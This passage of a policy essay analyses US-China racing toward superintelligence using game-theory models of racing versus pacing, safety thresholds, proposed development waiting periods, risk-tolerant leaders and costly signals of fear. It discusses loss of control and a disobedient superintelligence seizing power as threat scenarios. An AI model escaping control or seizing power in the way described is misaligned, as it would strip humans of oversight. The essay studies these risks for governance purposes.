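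To remove that fear, the builder would have to share something closer to power, such as chips, the AI models themselves or a say in how everyone uses them. It could ask the laggard to show restraint in return, as in the bargains that *The IAEA Solution* models. But if the offer came from Washington, Beijing could reasonably object as Gorbachev did, and ask why a government that restricts sales of advanced chips would hand over something far more valuable.

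### Checking the claim together

Joint verification would let scientists from both countries examine the system, its training and the evidence that it was safe. It would be most valuable if the builder's claim to have solved alignment was false. Outsiders might notice a flaw that the builder's own scientists had missed or had reason to overlook, and the builder would then regain a justified fear of losing control.

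If the claim was true, verifying it would help less than it seems. In the table above, verification would move the rival from the second row to the first, reducing its expected loss from 1.30 to 1.02. The rival would stop worrying about ruin, but it would be sure that its opponent would soon have an obedient superintelligence. Proof of alignment removes a reason for sabotage only if the rival also has some protection from domination.

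The builder would have its own reasons to refuse. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have gained concessions by showing Russia its strength. But Russia would not have believed mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan. A convincing demonstration of alignment might likewise reveal how the builder's system worked and how to sabotage it.

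### Agreeing in advance on what would count as proof

The two governments could agree on a standard for proving alignment before either claims to have solved it, while neither knows which of them the standard would favour. After such a claim, the government making it would want a standard that its system already met, and its rival would want one that the system could not meet soon.

One possible standard is the "broad scientific consensus" required by the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Roussel and colleagues quote. This is demanding in principle, but it leaves open which scientists would decide and how many would have to agree. Two governments would need something more exact. For example, they could specify how much access each side's experts would get and how often the tests must catch systems that researchers had deliberately made dangerous. A required detection rate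 would address cases where Washington trusts a test and Beijing does not, although systems built to be caught might be easier to catch than a superintelligence.

An agreed standard would be useful mainly inside the builder's own government, before it became confident of winning. A company or ministry that announced a solution would have to meet a test that the government's leaders had accepted while they still feared losing control and saw no prospect of winning soon. Once the builder was confident of winning, the standard could not force it to wait. The standard would have to cover small advances as well as a dramatic breakthrough, because a government might lose its fear gradually.

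## Racing up to the limit of what seems controllable

A shared fear of losing control gives two governments a reason to stop at the limit of what they think they can control, but little reason to stop sooner. A government may be certain that AI beyond some level of capability would escape control, and still think its own next system falls well short of that level. Below that level, each advance brings money, power and a lead over its rival at no apparent risk, so the government can keep racing without believing that alignment is solved.

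### A safety threshold that rises slowly

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race of this kind between two firms. Each firm can change its speed at any time, between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), whereas in their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could not start again. A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the capability of the more advanced firm is the "capability frontier".

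The model also has a safety threshold, the highest level of AI capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than racing speed, so firms that keep racing eventually exceed it. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) grows with the gap between the frontier and the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

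Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

In this model, firms that cooperate race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Even this careful outcome puts the frontier exactly at the threshold, because stopping earlier would reduce a firm's profit without making anyone safer.

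### When firms race and when they pace

The outcome depends on λ, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, rising hazard. Calling an outcome stable if neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour:

- only racing is stable if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β);
- racing and pacing are both stable if λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α;
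- only pacing is stable if λ is above (1 − g)α.

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β from its rival's, so the extra speed is worth only α − β. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α, because its rival advances anyway. A danger great enough to make both firms prefer joint pacing may therefore be too small to make either slow down alone.

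One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The values below are for firms that start level at the threshold, relative to their initial rate of profit.

| Hazard (λ) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

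The middle row is a trust dilemma. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader races, it gets 0.345. If it slows down until its rival draws level, it gets 0.370 when the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 when the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race again. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it sees more than a 17 per cent chance that its rival will pace too.

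Hostility widens the middle region. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because when both firms race, they mostly cancel out each other's gains. The upper cutoff stays at 1, so neither firm is any more willing to slow down alone. Bitter rivals would therefore prefer joint pacing at lower levels of danger than friendly rivals would, but they would have to trust each other to get it over a wider range of danger levels.

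Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because racing then adds less speed. Making AI less dangerous beyond the threshold makes pacing harder to sustain and can turn stable pacing into a race, much like the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found.

### Running ahead and then waiting

A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Depending on the figures, that distance may be zero, or so large that the leader never pauses. Running ahead increases the leader's profits, but each step raises the hazard, and the danger continues during the pause because the systems it has built remain beyond the threshold.

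In another of the paper's examples, λ is 0.2018 and the upper cutoff is 0.2, so perpetual racing is not stable. A leader that is past the threshold still races a little further before pausing.

Two equally advanced firms that are slightly past the threshold both pause. If they are far past it, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to danger during the wait. Pacing therefore has to begin before firms get too far past the threshold.

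The leader also loses its lead by waiting. Even if it reaches the threshold first, it can then advance only as fast as the threshold moves, while its rival keeps racing and catches up. An American government that feared Chinese dominance would find that very hard to accept.

### Hidden progress

AI companies often have more capable systems in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag before new capabilities affect profits and risk and become visible to the rival. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. At low hazards, pacing fails however short the lag is. At intermediate hazards, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and at high hazards it survives any lag.

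With the figures above and a constant hazard beyond the threshold, pacing is possible only if the lag is at most 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, or 0.61 when it is 0.9. More fear can therefore compensate for less openness, within limits.

As in the many-round model by Abraham and colleagues, the threat of permanent racing deters the firms from cheating at intermediate hazards. This deterrence doesn't require sabotage, but a firm that carries out the threat endangers itself.

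Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* gives another reason for quick detection. A firm that keeps racing after its rival stops gains only the progress it can make before it learns that the rival has stopped. When news travels fast, this gain is small, and the frontier's maximum overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the average delay in learning of the stop.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research. Governments would find this harder to arrange because inspections can expose secrets.

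*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models firms that maximise profits, though it says in a footnote that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". A government would lose much more than profits in a disaster, which should favour pacing. But in the model a rival's progress does gradual harm, and no lead is ever decisive. A state would have a stronger reason to dash for a given level of capability if it thought the first to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

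### When nobody knows where the limit is

Both firms in the model can see the safety threshold, but real governments could only estimate it, so two governments that wanted to stay below it could still cross it.

Suppose two sides each race until they reach their own estimate of the limit. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 units of capability. Each side then has a 50 per cent chance of passing the true limit, so the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent. The higher estimate determines how far the frontier goes, and on average it is 5.6 units beyond the true limit (10 divided by the square root of π). Neither side has to be reckless or biased for this to happen.

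| What the two sides do | Chance that at least one oversteps |
|---|---|
| Each stops at its own estimate | 75% |
| One stops 10 units short of its estimate, the other at its estimate | 58% |
| Each stops 10 units short of its own estimate | 29% |
| They average their estimates and both stop 10 units short | 8% |

One side's caution achieves fairly little if the other goes up to its estimate of the limit. Better measurement isn't enough on its own. If both sides halved their errors but still left no margin, the chance of overstepping would remain 75 per cent, although the average overshoot would fall to 2.8 units. With a 10-unit margin, the same improvement would cut the chance from 29 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

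The errors might not be independent, because American and Chinese researchers read many of the same papers and use similar tests. If both sides always made the same error, the chance of overstepping would be 50 per cent with no margin and 16 per cent with a 10-unit margin, and averaging their estimates would not reduce it. A shared weakness in the tests could also make both estimates too high.

Going past the limit would not necessarily cause immediate disaster. If the danger grew with the distance past the limit, a small error noticed quickly might do no harm. But the side that stopped first would see its rival pass what it considered the limit. It might decide that its own estimate had been too cautious, or that the danger now existed whether it stopped or not, and either conclusion could lead it to start racing again.

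### The most optimistic side decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several agents can take a step that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is wise, because the most optimistic agent decides. Their formula gives the 29 per cent above for two agents who each have a 16 per cent chance of error. With four such agents, the figure is about 50 per cent, so rival companies within each country would make the problem worse.

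Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. Similarly, a government could ask what it should believe about the limit if its estimate were the higher of the two. In one of their examples, a lone agent should act on any favourable estimate, but if there are two agents, each should act only if its estimated benefit is at least about half a standard deviation above zero.

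The paper's agents all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is, but Washington and Beijing also want to beat each other. If either kept a wider safety margin, it would fall behind while its rival shared the added safety, so both would be tempted to trim their margins.

If each side could use the threat of sabotage to reliably stop the other's project at the point where it thought control would end, the lower of their two estimates, rather than the higher, would determine where both stopped. The chance of overstepping the point where control is actually lost would be 25 per cent with no margin and less than 3 per cent with a margin of 10 units. This benefit depends on both sides fearing a loss of control, since a government without that fear would have no such limit to enforce.

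Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same curse affects agents who can block a step. An overly pessimistic government could sabotage safe projects.

### Brinkmanship without a visible brink

A race towards a shared disaster resembles brinkmanship, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his account, a state in a crisis deliberately raises the risk of a war that neither side wants, hoping the other will give way first. He pictured the brink as a slope that steepens towards a chasm, where each step makes a slip more likely. The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises in a similar way.

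Brinkmanship restrains rivals only because both recognise that the risk is growing, even if neither knows which step will be fatal. In an AI race, no one knows where control would be lost, or even where the risk starts to rise. A government that thinks the limit is far away won't feel endangered by its rival's next advance, so it has no reason to give way. The rival is probably trying to get ahead rather than to frighten it, and the danger is a by-product. A state that backs down in a crisis can usually reduce the danger at once, whereas pausing AI development leaves existing systems in place.

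*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) gives a better picture of this ignorance, in which someone drives at 90 km/h through thick fog, knowing that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Häggström argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop. The analogy leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the edge further away. In that case, driving slowly enough could keep the car from ever reaching it, but the driver still could not tell how slow that is.

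### Amodei's waiting period

A mandatory waiting period would limit the speed of AI development without requiring anyone to identify the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable. In November 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed one as part of an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). To prevent an intelligence recursion, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

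In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks, including loss of control, can keep up. But he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not gain dominance by building AI first.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, though it may extend this. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

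Critics mainly object that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports waiting periods in principle but estimates that this one would cause only a modest delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a similarly modest delay for superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
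|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delays are short because companies would continue their research with the best model that had finished its wait, which would be only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Both sets of estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland stresses that his figures are highly uncertain.

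In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but doubt that even this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

The benefit of any delay would depend on how companies used it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can move computing power into safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, safety advances at a fixed rate. If racing at full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces that chance to 51 per cent. A 60 to 90 day wait would also allow more testing. In the estimation example, though, more accurate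 tests make overstepping less likely only if each side also leaves a margin.

The rule would also be difficult to enforce. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could break it on computers that nobody was monitoring, so auditors would need to know how the company used its computing power. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting the waiting period when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because banning this might encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. The frontier could therefore keep advancing during the safety tests.

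Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days while recommending at least 60 fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm would like everyone to slow down but expects to lose by slowing down alone. Häggström rejects this reasoning and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race. The November plan partly addresses Karpf's concern by giving a government agency power over the length of the wait.

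None of this would bind China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without losing its advantage, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and less to steal. These are good reasons to think Washington could wait two or three months by itself without losing its lead. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with Beijing.

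## Leaders who want dominance or accept a high risk of ruin

A leader can understand the danger of losing control of superintelligence and still pursue it. Some leaders want dominance so much that they would rather take the risk than live as a rival's equal. Others accept gambles that most people would refuse. Still others expect to lose office, or their lives, whatever they do, so they have little more to lose in a catastrophe. All of them might look equally reckless from abroad, but a threat or an offer that stops one may have no effect on another.

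### Wanting dominance

Ambition fits easily into the earlier illustration of deterrence, where V is the value of a safe win. A builder holds back if it thinks the chance of sabotage, m, is high enough:

m > (G − b) / (G + k), where G = (1 − q)V − qC

As before, q is the chance of ruin, C is the loss from ruin, the builder gets b = 0.3 from holding back, and it loses k = 0.2 if sabotaged. With q at 15 per cent and C at 3, raising V from 1 to 3 raises G from 0.40 to 2.10. The chance of sabotage needed to deter the builder then rises from 17 to 78 per cent.

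| Value of a safe win (V) | Chance of sabotage needed when q = 15% | Chance of ruin at which the leader stops without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 34% |
| 3 | 78% | 45% |
| 5 | 88% | 59% |

A builder that doubts sabotage can do more than delay its project will probably put the chance of being stopped below 78 per cent. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, the rival has to threaten a loss of 3.9, which is worse than ruin. The rival could instead offer a share in a joint project, but the share would have to be worth about 1.4, nearly half of what this leader expects from outright dominance.

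Tripling V has the same effect as dividing every other payoff by three. Roussel and colleagues fix the value of a safe win at 1, so on their scale this leader's C is 1 instead of 3, below the 1.59 at which evenly matched states start to hold back alongside a careful rival. A government that knows exactly how bad ruin would be may still have a low C because it is ambitious, and further warnings about the danger would then do little to change its mind.

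Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing is self-defeating is also weaker when applied to such a leader, because they address it to governments that put survival first. A leader who wants hegemony for its own sake could accept everything they say about the dangers and still think hegemony is worth the risk.

The value of dominance depends partly on what the winner could do with it. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear-armed states can answer coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war. In his view, even a vastly superior arms industry would give a state little ability to take over or coerce North Korea. A leader who believed this would have a lower V, but one who already wanted to dominate others might be reluctant to believe it.

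### "Better dead than Red"

Officials without great ambition might also accept the double-digit risk of losing control that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They write that some officials might gamble if the choice was to "risk omnicide or lose".

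Taken literally, the slogan expresses a preference for death over defeat, but an official could accept a double-digit risk of ruin without that preference. Suppose the official values a safe win at 1, defeat at −1 and ruin at −10, and that racing guarantees first place while holding back guarantees defeat. Racing is then the better choice until the chance of ruin reaches about 18 per cent, even though the official considers ruin ten times as bad as defeat. If a dependable mutual halt worth 0.3 were also available, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 6 per cent.

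Much of this official's tolerance for risk therefore comes from expecting the rival to go ahead. The same expectation drives the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Reassurance could help with an official like this, but would do much less to change a leader who wants to dominate a rival that has already stopped.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep closer to the standard of the physicist Arthur Compton. Robert Oppenheimer asked him what chance of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million at most. A 15 per cent risk is 50,000 times as high. But calculations put the risk below Compton's limit, so the Manhattan Project never had to choose between keeping to it and building the bomb.

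In October 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviet Union going to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. This suggests that a fairly cautious leader can knowingly run a double-digit risk of catastrophe when the alternatives look bad. The crisis is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Kennedy gave the figure afterwards and a war might have stopped short of destroying both countries. He could also adjust his policy from day to day, whereas a government that lost control of a superintelligence might have no chance to change its policy.

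### Accepting gambles that others refuse

A higher V cannot represent a leader who differs only in having a greater appetite for risk. The formula compares only averages, so it rates a gamble and a sure payoff equal to the gamble's average as equally good, whereas a risk-acceptant leader prefers the gamble. To represent that preference, the formula has to convert each payoff into how much the leader minds or enjoys it, using a curve whose shape may depend on what the leader is used to.

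Prospect theory, which psychologists developed to explain decisions under risk, describes one such curve. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the situation they consider normal. They tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses, and a loss usually affects them more than an equal gain. The political scientist Rose McDermott applied the theory to four cases in American foreign policy to explain why leaders facing losses take greater risks.

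A leader's reference point, the outcome they consider normal, can matter as much as ambition. The builder in the earlier example had V = 1 and C = 3. If feelings grow with the square root of a gain or loss and losses count double, a leader in that position who considers equality with the rival normal sees holding back as no change, winning as a gain of 0.7 and ruin as a loss of 3.3. An 11 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter this leader.

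Now suppose that the leader considers supremacy normal. Winning then counts as no change, holding back as a loss of 0.7, sabotage as a loss of 1.2 and ruin as a loss of 4. With the same payoffs and the same curve, the chance of sabotage must be above 67 per cent to deter the leader. On these invented figures, a state that takes its lead for granted is much harder to deter than one that sees the lead as a bonus. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's insistence that America leads China "and will continue to do so", which sounds like taking the lead for granted, though it may only be campaign language.

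In prospect theory, people also often give unlikely outcomes too much weight, which the example leaves out. A small chance of ruin might therefore frighten a leader more than the formula implies.

Most experiments on prospect theory use ordinary people, but Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament. The politicians departed from the option with the best average outcome in the direction the theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. Their reference point seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. If heads of government are similar, a leader may gamble because of a fall in the polls rather than a loss suffered by the country.

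Politicians may also like risk more than other people to begin with. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey from late 2011 in which members of the Bundestag were far more risk-loving than average people, and even more risk-loving than the self-employed. But people who like risk in general aren't necessarily willing to gamble with a country's survival.

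Leaders' careers are another clue to how they handle risk. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam reported in 2014 that heads of state who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start militarised disputes. These findings are averages across many leaders and mostly minor conflicts, so a foreign intelligence service could learn only a little from them about how a particular leader would respond to a 15 per cent chance of ruin.

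One experiment suggests that temperament may matter less than position in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched 338 participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff. It also raised the chance that the participant would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

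The participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, and those who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose differently, on average, from those who faced 60 per cent. But participants were more likely to take the unsafe option after their opponent had taken it and when they were falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these two effects in exploratory analysis, after their preregistered predictions failed. The setback also affected only the person who took the risk, so the experiment shows how people respond to competition but not to a danger that would ruin their opponent too.

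A threat of sabotage could make a builder more willing to gamble. *A Preference for War* (Trager, 2024) examines how the prospect of an unfair settlement can make leaders risk-loving, and finds that leaders have less incentive to accept terms that appear imposed on them. A halt under threat of missile strikes would look imposed to almost anyone. In the formula, b would fall while the rival was trying to raise m. A mutual halt that both governments announced together would reduce this problem, even if threats had produced it.

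In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller is more reassuring about leaders in general. He writes that they tend to be averse to knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, and that major wars usually happen in good part because clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. If he is right, leaders are more likely to underestimate the chance of losing control than to know it and not mind.

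### Having little to lose

For a leader who expects to fall from power anyway, holding back has lost most of its value, even if that leader doesn't want dominance or enjoy risk. Suppose that losing power is worth −2, that sabotage would certainly bring the leader down, and that a safe win would keep the leader in office. The payoffs are otherwise unchanged, with V = 1, C = 3 and q at 15 per cent.

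A 4 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter a leader who is secure as long as the project is not attacked. If holding back would bring a 50 per cent chance of losing power, its average value falls to −0.85, and the required chance of sabotage rises to 52 per cent. If the leader is sure to fall after holding back, no chance of sabotage short of certainty will deter them. Harsher threats do not help either if the leader has nothing left that the rival could take.

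Political scientists call this behaviour gambling for resurrection, after a 1994 model by George Downs and David Rocke in which voters cannot tell whether a leader is fighting for the country's sake or their own. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that the same behaviour can occur without hidden information. The leaders in its model care only about staying in office and need the support of more than half of the people who can remove them. A slightly better outcome greatly improves the chance of staying in office for a leader who is close to losing that majority, but hardly changes it for one who is safe.

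With 200 such people, their formula gives a leader who settles for 40 per cent of what is in dispute about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. An even gamble between 20 and 60 per cent has the same average but raises that chance to 46 per cent. A leader who could settle for 60 per cent does better by settling, which gives a 92 per cent chance of staying in office, than by taking an even gamble between 40 and 80 per cent, which gives 54 per cent. Fearon has argued that risk-acceptant leaders are rare. Goemans and Fey reply that this applies to leaders who seek risk whatever their situation, and that leaders who seek it only when they are losing seem quite common.

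Their main case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. By their account, the German leadership was desperate for a peace good enough to satisfy its supporters, and it launched the campaign knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. In the model, too, an opponent can sometimes prevent a gamble by conceding enough, but may be unwilling to concede that much.

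How a leader expects to lose office also matters. In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans studied more than 80 years of conflicts, along with Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918. They argue that leaders who expect a coup or revolution have much to gain from international conflict and little to lose, while the opposite is true of leaders who expect to leave through elections. A promise of safe retirement might therefore do more to restrain a frightened dictator than another threat, although few rivals could make such a promise.

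Governments can also feel cornered. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race could plausibly feel the same way. He also allows that they might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then make better use of it, in which case they would not be desperate.

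The clearest case from the nuclear age is Fidel Castro's letter to Nikita Khrushchev of 26 October 1962, written when Castro expected an American attack within days. Castro wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union should eliminate the danger for ever, however harsh the solution. Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike and replied that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear war. Castro answered that he had known Cuba would be annihilated in such a war.

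Castro's letters show that a head of government who expects to lose everything may recommend a course that would destroy his own country. They do not show that Castro would have given the order himself. The Soviet Union controlled the strategic missiles, and he was writing about what to do after an invasion that he thought would lead to nuclear war anyway. Khrushchev, who still had a great deal to lose, withdrew the missiles. If the leader of a superintelligence project were desperate, that leader, unlike Castro, would also have the means to act.

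### What might still restrain such leaders

A leader who wants to dominate the world with a superintelligence needs one that obeys. In the illustration, each extra percentage point of risk lowers the expected payoff by about 0.04 for a builder with V = 1 and by 0.06 for one with V = 3, because it makes the prize less likely and ruin more likely. Ambitious leaders therefore have more reason than others to pay for alignment research and to slow down when they have a comfortable lead. But this affects how they build superintelligence more than whether they build it, and they may be quick to believe a scientist who tells them that alignment is solved.

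Autocrats may fear this danger most, since subordinates with too much power are a familiar threat to them. A superintelligence that stopped taking orders would be far more capable of seizing power than any general. But an obedient one could replace the soldiers and police whose loyalty the ruler doubts. The power at home that worries Katzke and Futerman could therefore be an insecure ruler's best reason to want a superintelligence. Such a ruler has both a higher V and a greater fear of disobedience, and may respond by keeping the project small and closely watched.

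Institutions can also stop a reckless leader. A president or general secretary depends on officials, officers and engineers who may not share the leader's ambitions and who would die in the same catastrophe. But relying on institutions is risky, because they can also push a leader to gamble. In the model by Goemans and Fey, the leader gambles to satisfy the people who could remove him. Institutions restrain a leader only if those people would punish him more for racing dangerously than for losing the race.

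*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires keeping destabilising AI in the hands of rational actors, and it recommends preventing the smuggling of chips to rogue regimes and extremists. This would not deal with leaders who want dominance or accept a high risk of ruin. Such leaders could be rational in pursuing what they want, and they could come to power in the United States or China, which already have the chips.

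The same qualities make a leader more willing to sabotage a rival. A leader who wants dominance loses the chance of it if a rival finishes first, and one who accepts gambles is less afraid that sabotage will lead to war. Two such leaders would have good reason to believe each other's threats but would still be slow to give in to them. Deterrence could fail, and one could attack the other, even if both feared ruin.

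### Companies and officials with private stakes

Founders and officials with a personal stake in a race fit the same categories as leaders. A founder who hopes for wealth and fame resembles a leader who wants dominance. An official who could ruin their career by recommending a halt, or a company that would go bankrupt if it slowed down, resembles a leader who expects to fall.

Private stakes can also make deterrence easier. A company whose whole business is in its data centres has more to lose from sabotage than a government that could rebuild them. If the company would lose 2 from sabotage instead of 0.2, a 4 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter a builder with V = 1 and C = 3. A government promise to compensate the company for foreign attacks would remove much of that caution.

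Companies may have a larger effect through what they tell their governments. Mueller points out that AI companies and individuals have strong incentives to oversell what the technology will do, because this attracts investment, and that they influence expectations more than the US government does. A president who believed them could end up with the same V as a leader who craves dominance. Better advice might lower that president's V, but it would not change the mind of a leader who really wanted dominance. A foreign government watching the project would have trouble telling which kind of leader it faced, or whether the president had made the decision at all.

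## Whether one government can believe another's professed fear

A government that fears losing control of superintelligence would like its rival to slow down, and so would a government that intends to win the race. Both have a reason to say that the technology frightens them, so a rival learns little from such a statement about which kind of government is making it.

Political scientists call a government's statement that it fears losing control of AI cheap talk, because the government loses nothing by saying so, whether or not it is true. As *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains, people cannot credibly share private information if their listeners know they have a reason to misstate it. A costly signal is an act that a state would lose too much by taking if it did not hold the belief it professes. The signal is credible because of what a dishonest state would lose by sending it, as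 Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, and an honest state may lose nothing.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is really afraid. A speech about the dangers of AI doesn't change that estimate if an unafraid rival would be just as likely to make it. But if 80 per cent of frightened states and only 20 per cent of unafraid ones would make some expensive gesture, seeing the gesture raises the estimate to 73 per cent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, an evenly matched state with C = 3 should hold back if it is at least 48 per cent sure that its rival will too. If only frightened states hold back, that state should hold back after seeing the gesture but not after hearing only the speech.

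### Kydd's account of reassurance

The standard theory of how rivals build trust comes from Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A reassuring gesture has to be risky enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not copy it, but not so risky that a trustworthy state would be afraid to make it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the theory in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

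Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have been giving up the forces it needed most, while one that wanted only to be safe could still rely on its nuclear weapons for protection.

In principle, superintelligence suits this kind of reassurance, because a frightened state has much to gain from it. In the earlier example, a state with C = 10 gets 0.50 if both sides hold back and −1.04 if its rival races, so it would give up as much as 1.54 to persuade the rival to hold back. A deceiver with C = 1 gets 0.57 by racing against a rival it has fooled and 0.28 by racing against one it has not, so it would give up only about 0.3. Any gesture that required a sacrifice between 0.3 and 1.54 would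 therefore distinguish the frightened state from the deceiver.

If a deceiver craved dominance, saw no risk of ruin and valued a safe win at 5, it would gain about 1.6 by fooling its rival, and would sacrifice more than the frightened state to be believed. A gesture that reduced its own chance of winning would still expose it, because that chance is what it wants. By giving up 33 percentage points, it would lose 1.65, more than it could gain by the trick, while the frightened state would lose 0.33.

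Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than such examples suggest. The most convincing gestures usually leave a state more exposed to its rival or to other countries, so even honest states hesitate to make them. If only 30 per cent of frightened states made the gesture in the first example, seeing it would raise the rival's confidence to 50 per cent instead of 73.

A state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to behave well until it does. According to Yoder, American observers in the early 2000s could not tell whether China was cooperating because its aims were limited or because cooperation let it keep growing without opposition. A government that expected an intelligence recursion to transform its position within months would have an even stronger reason to seem harmless until then.

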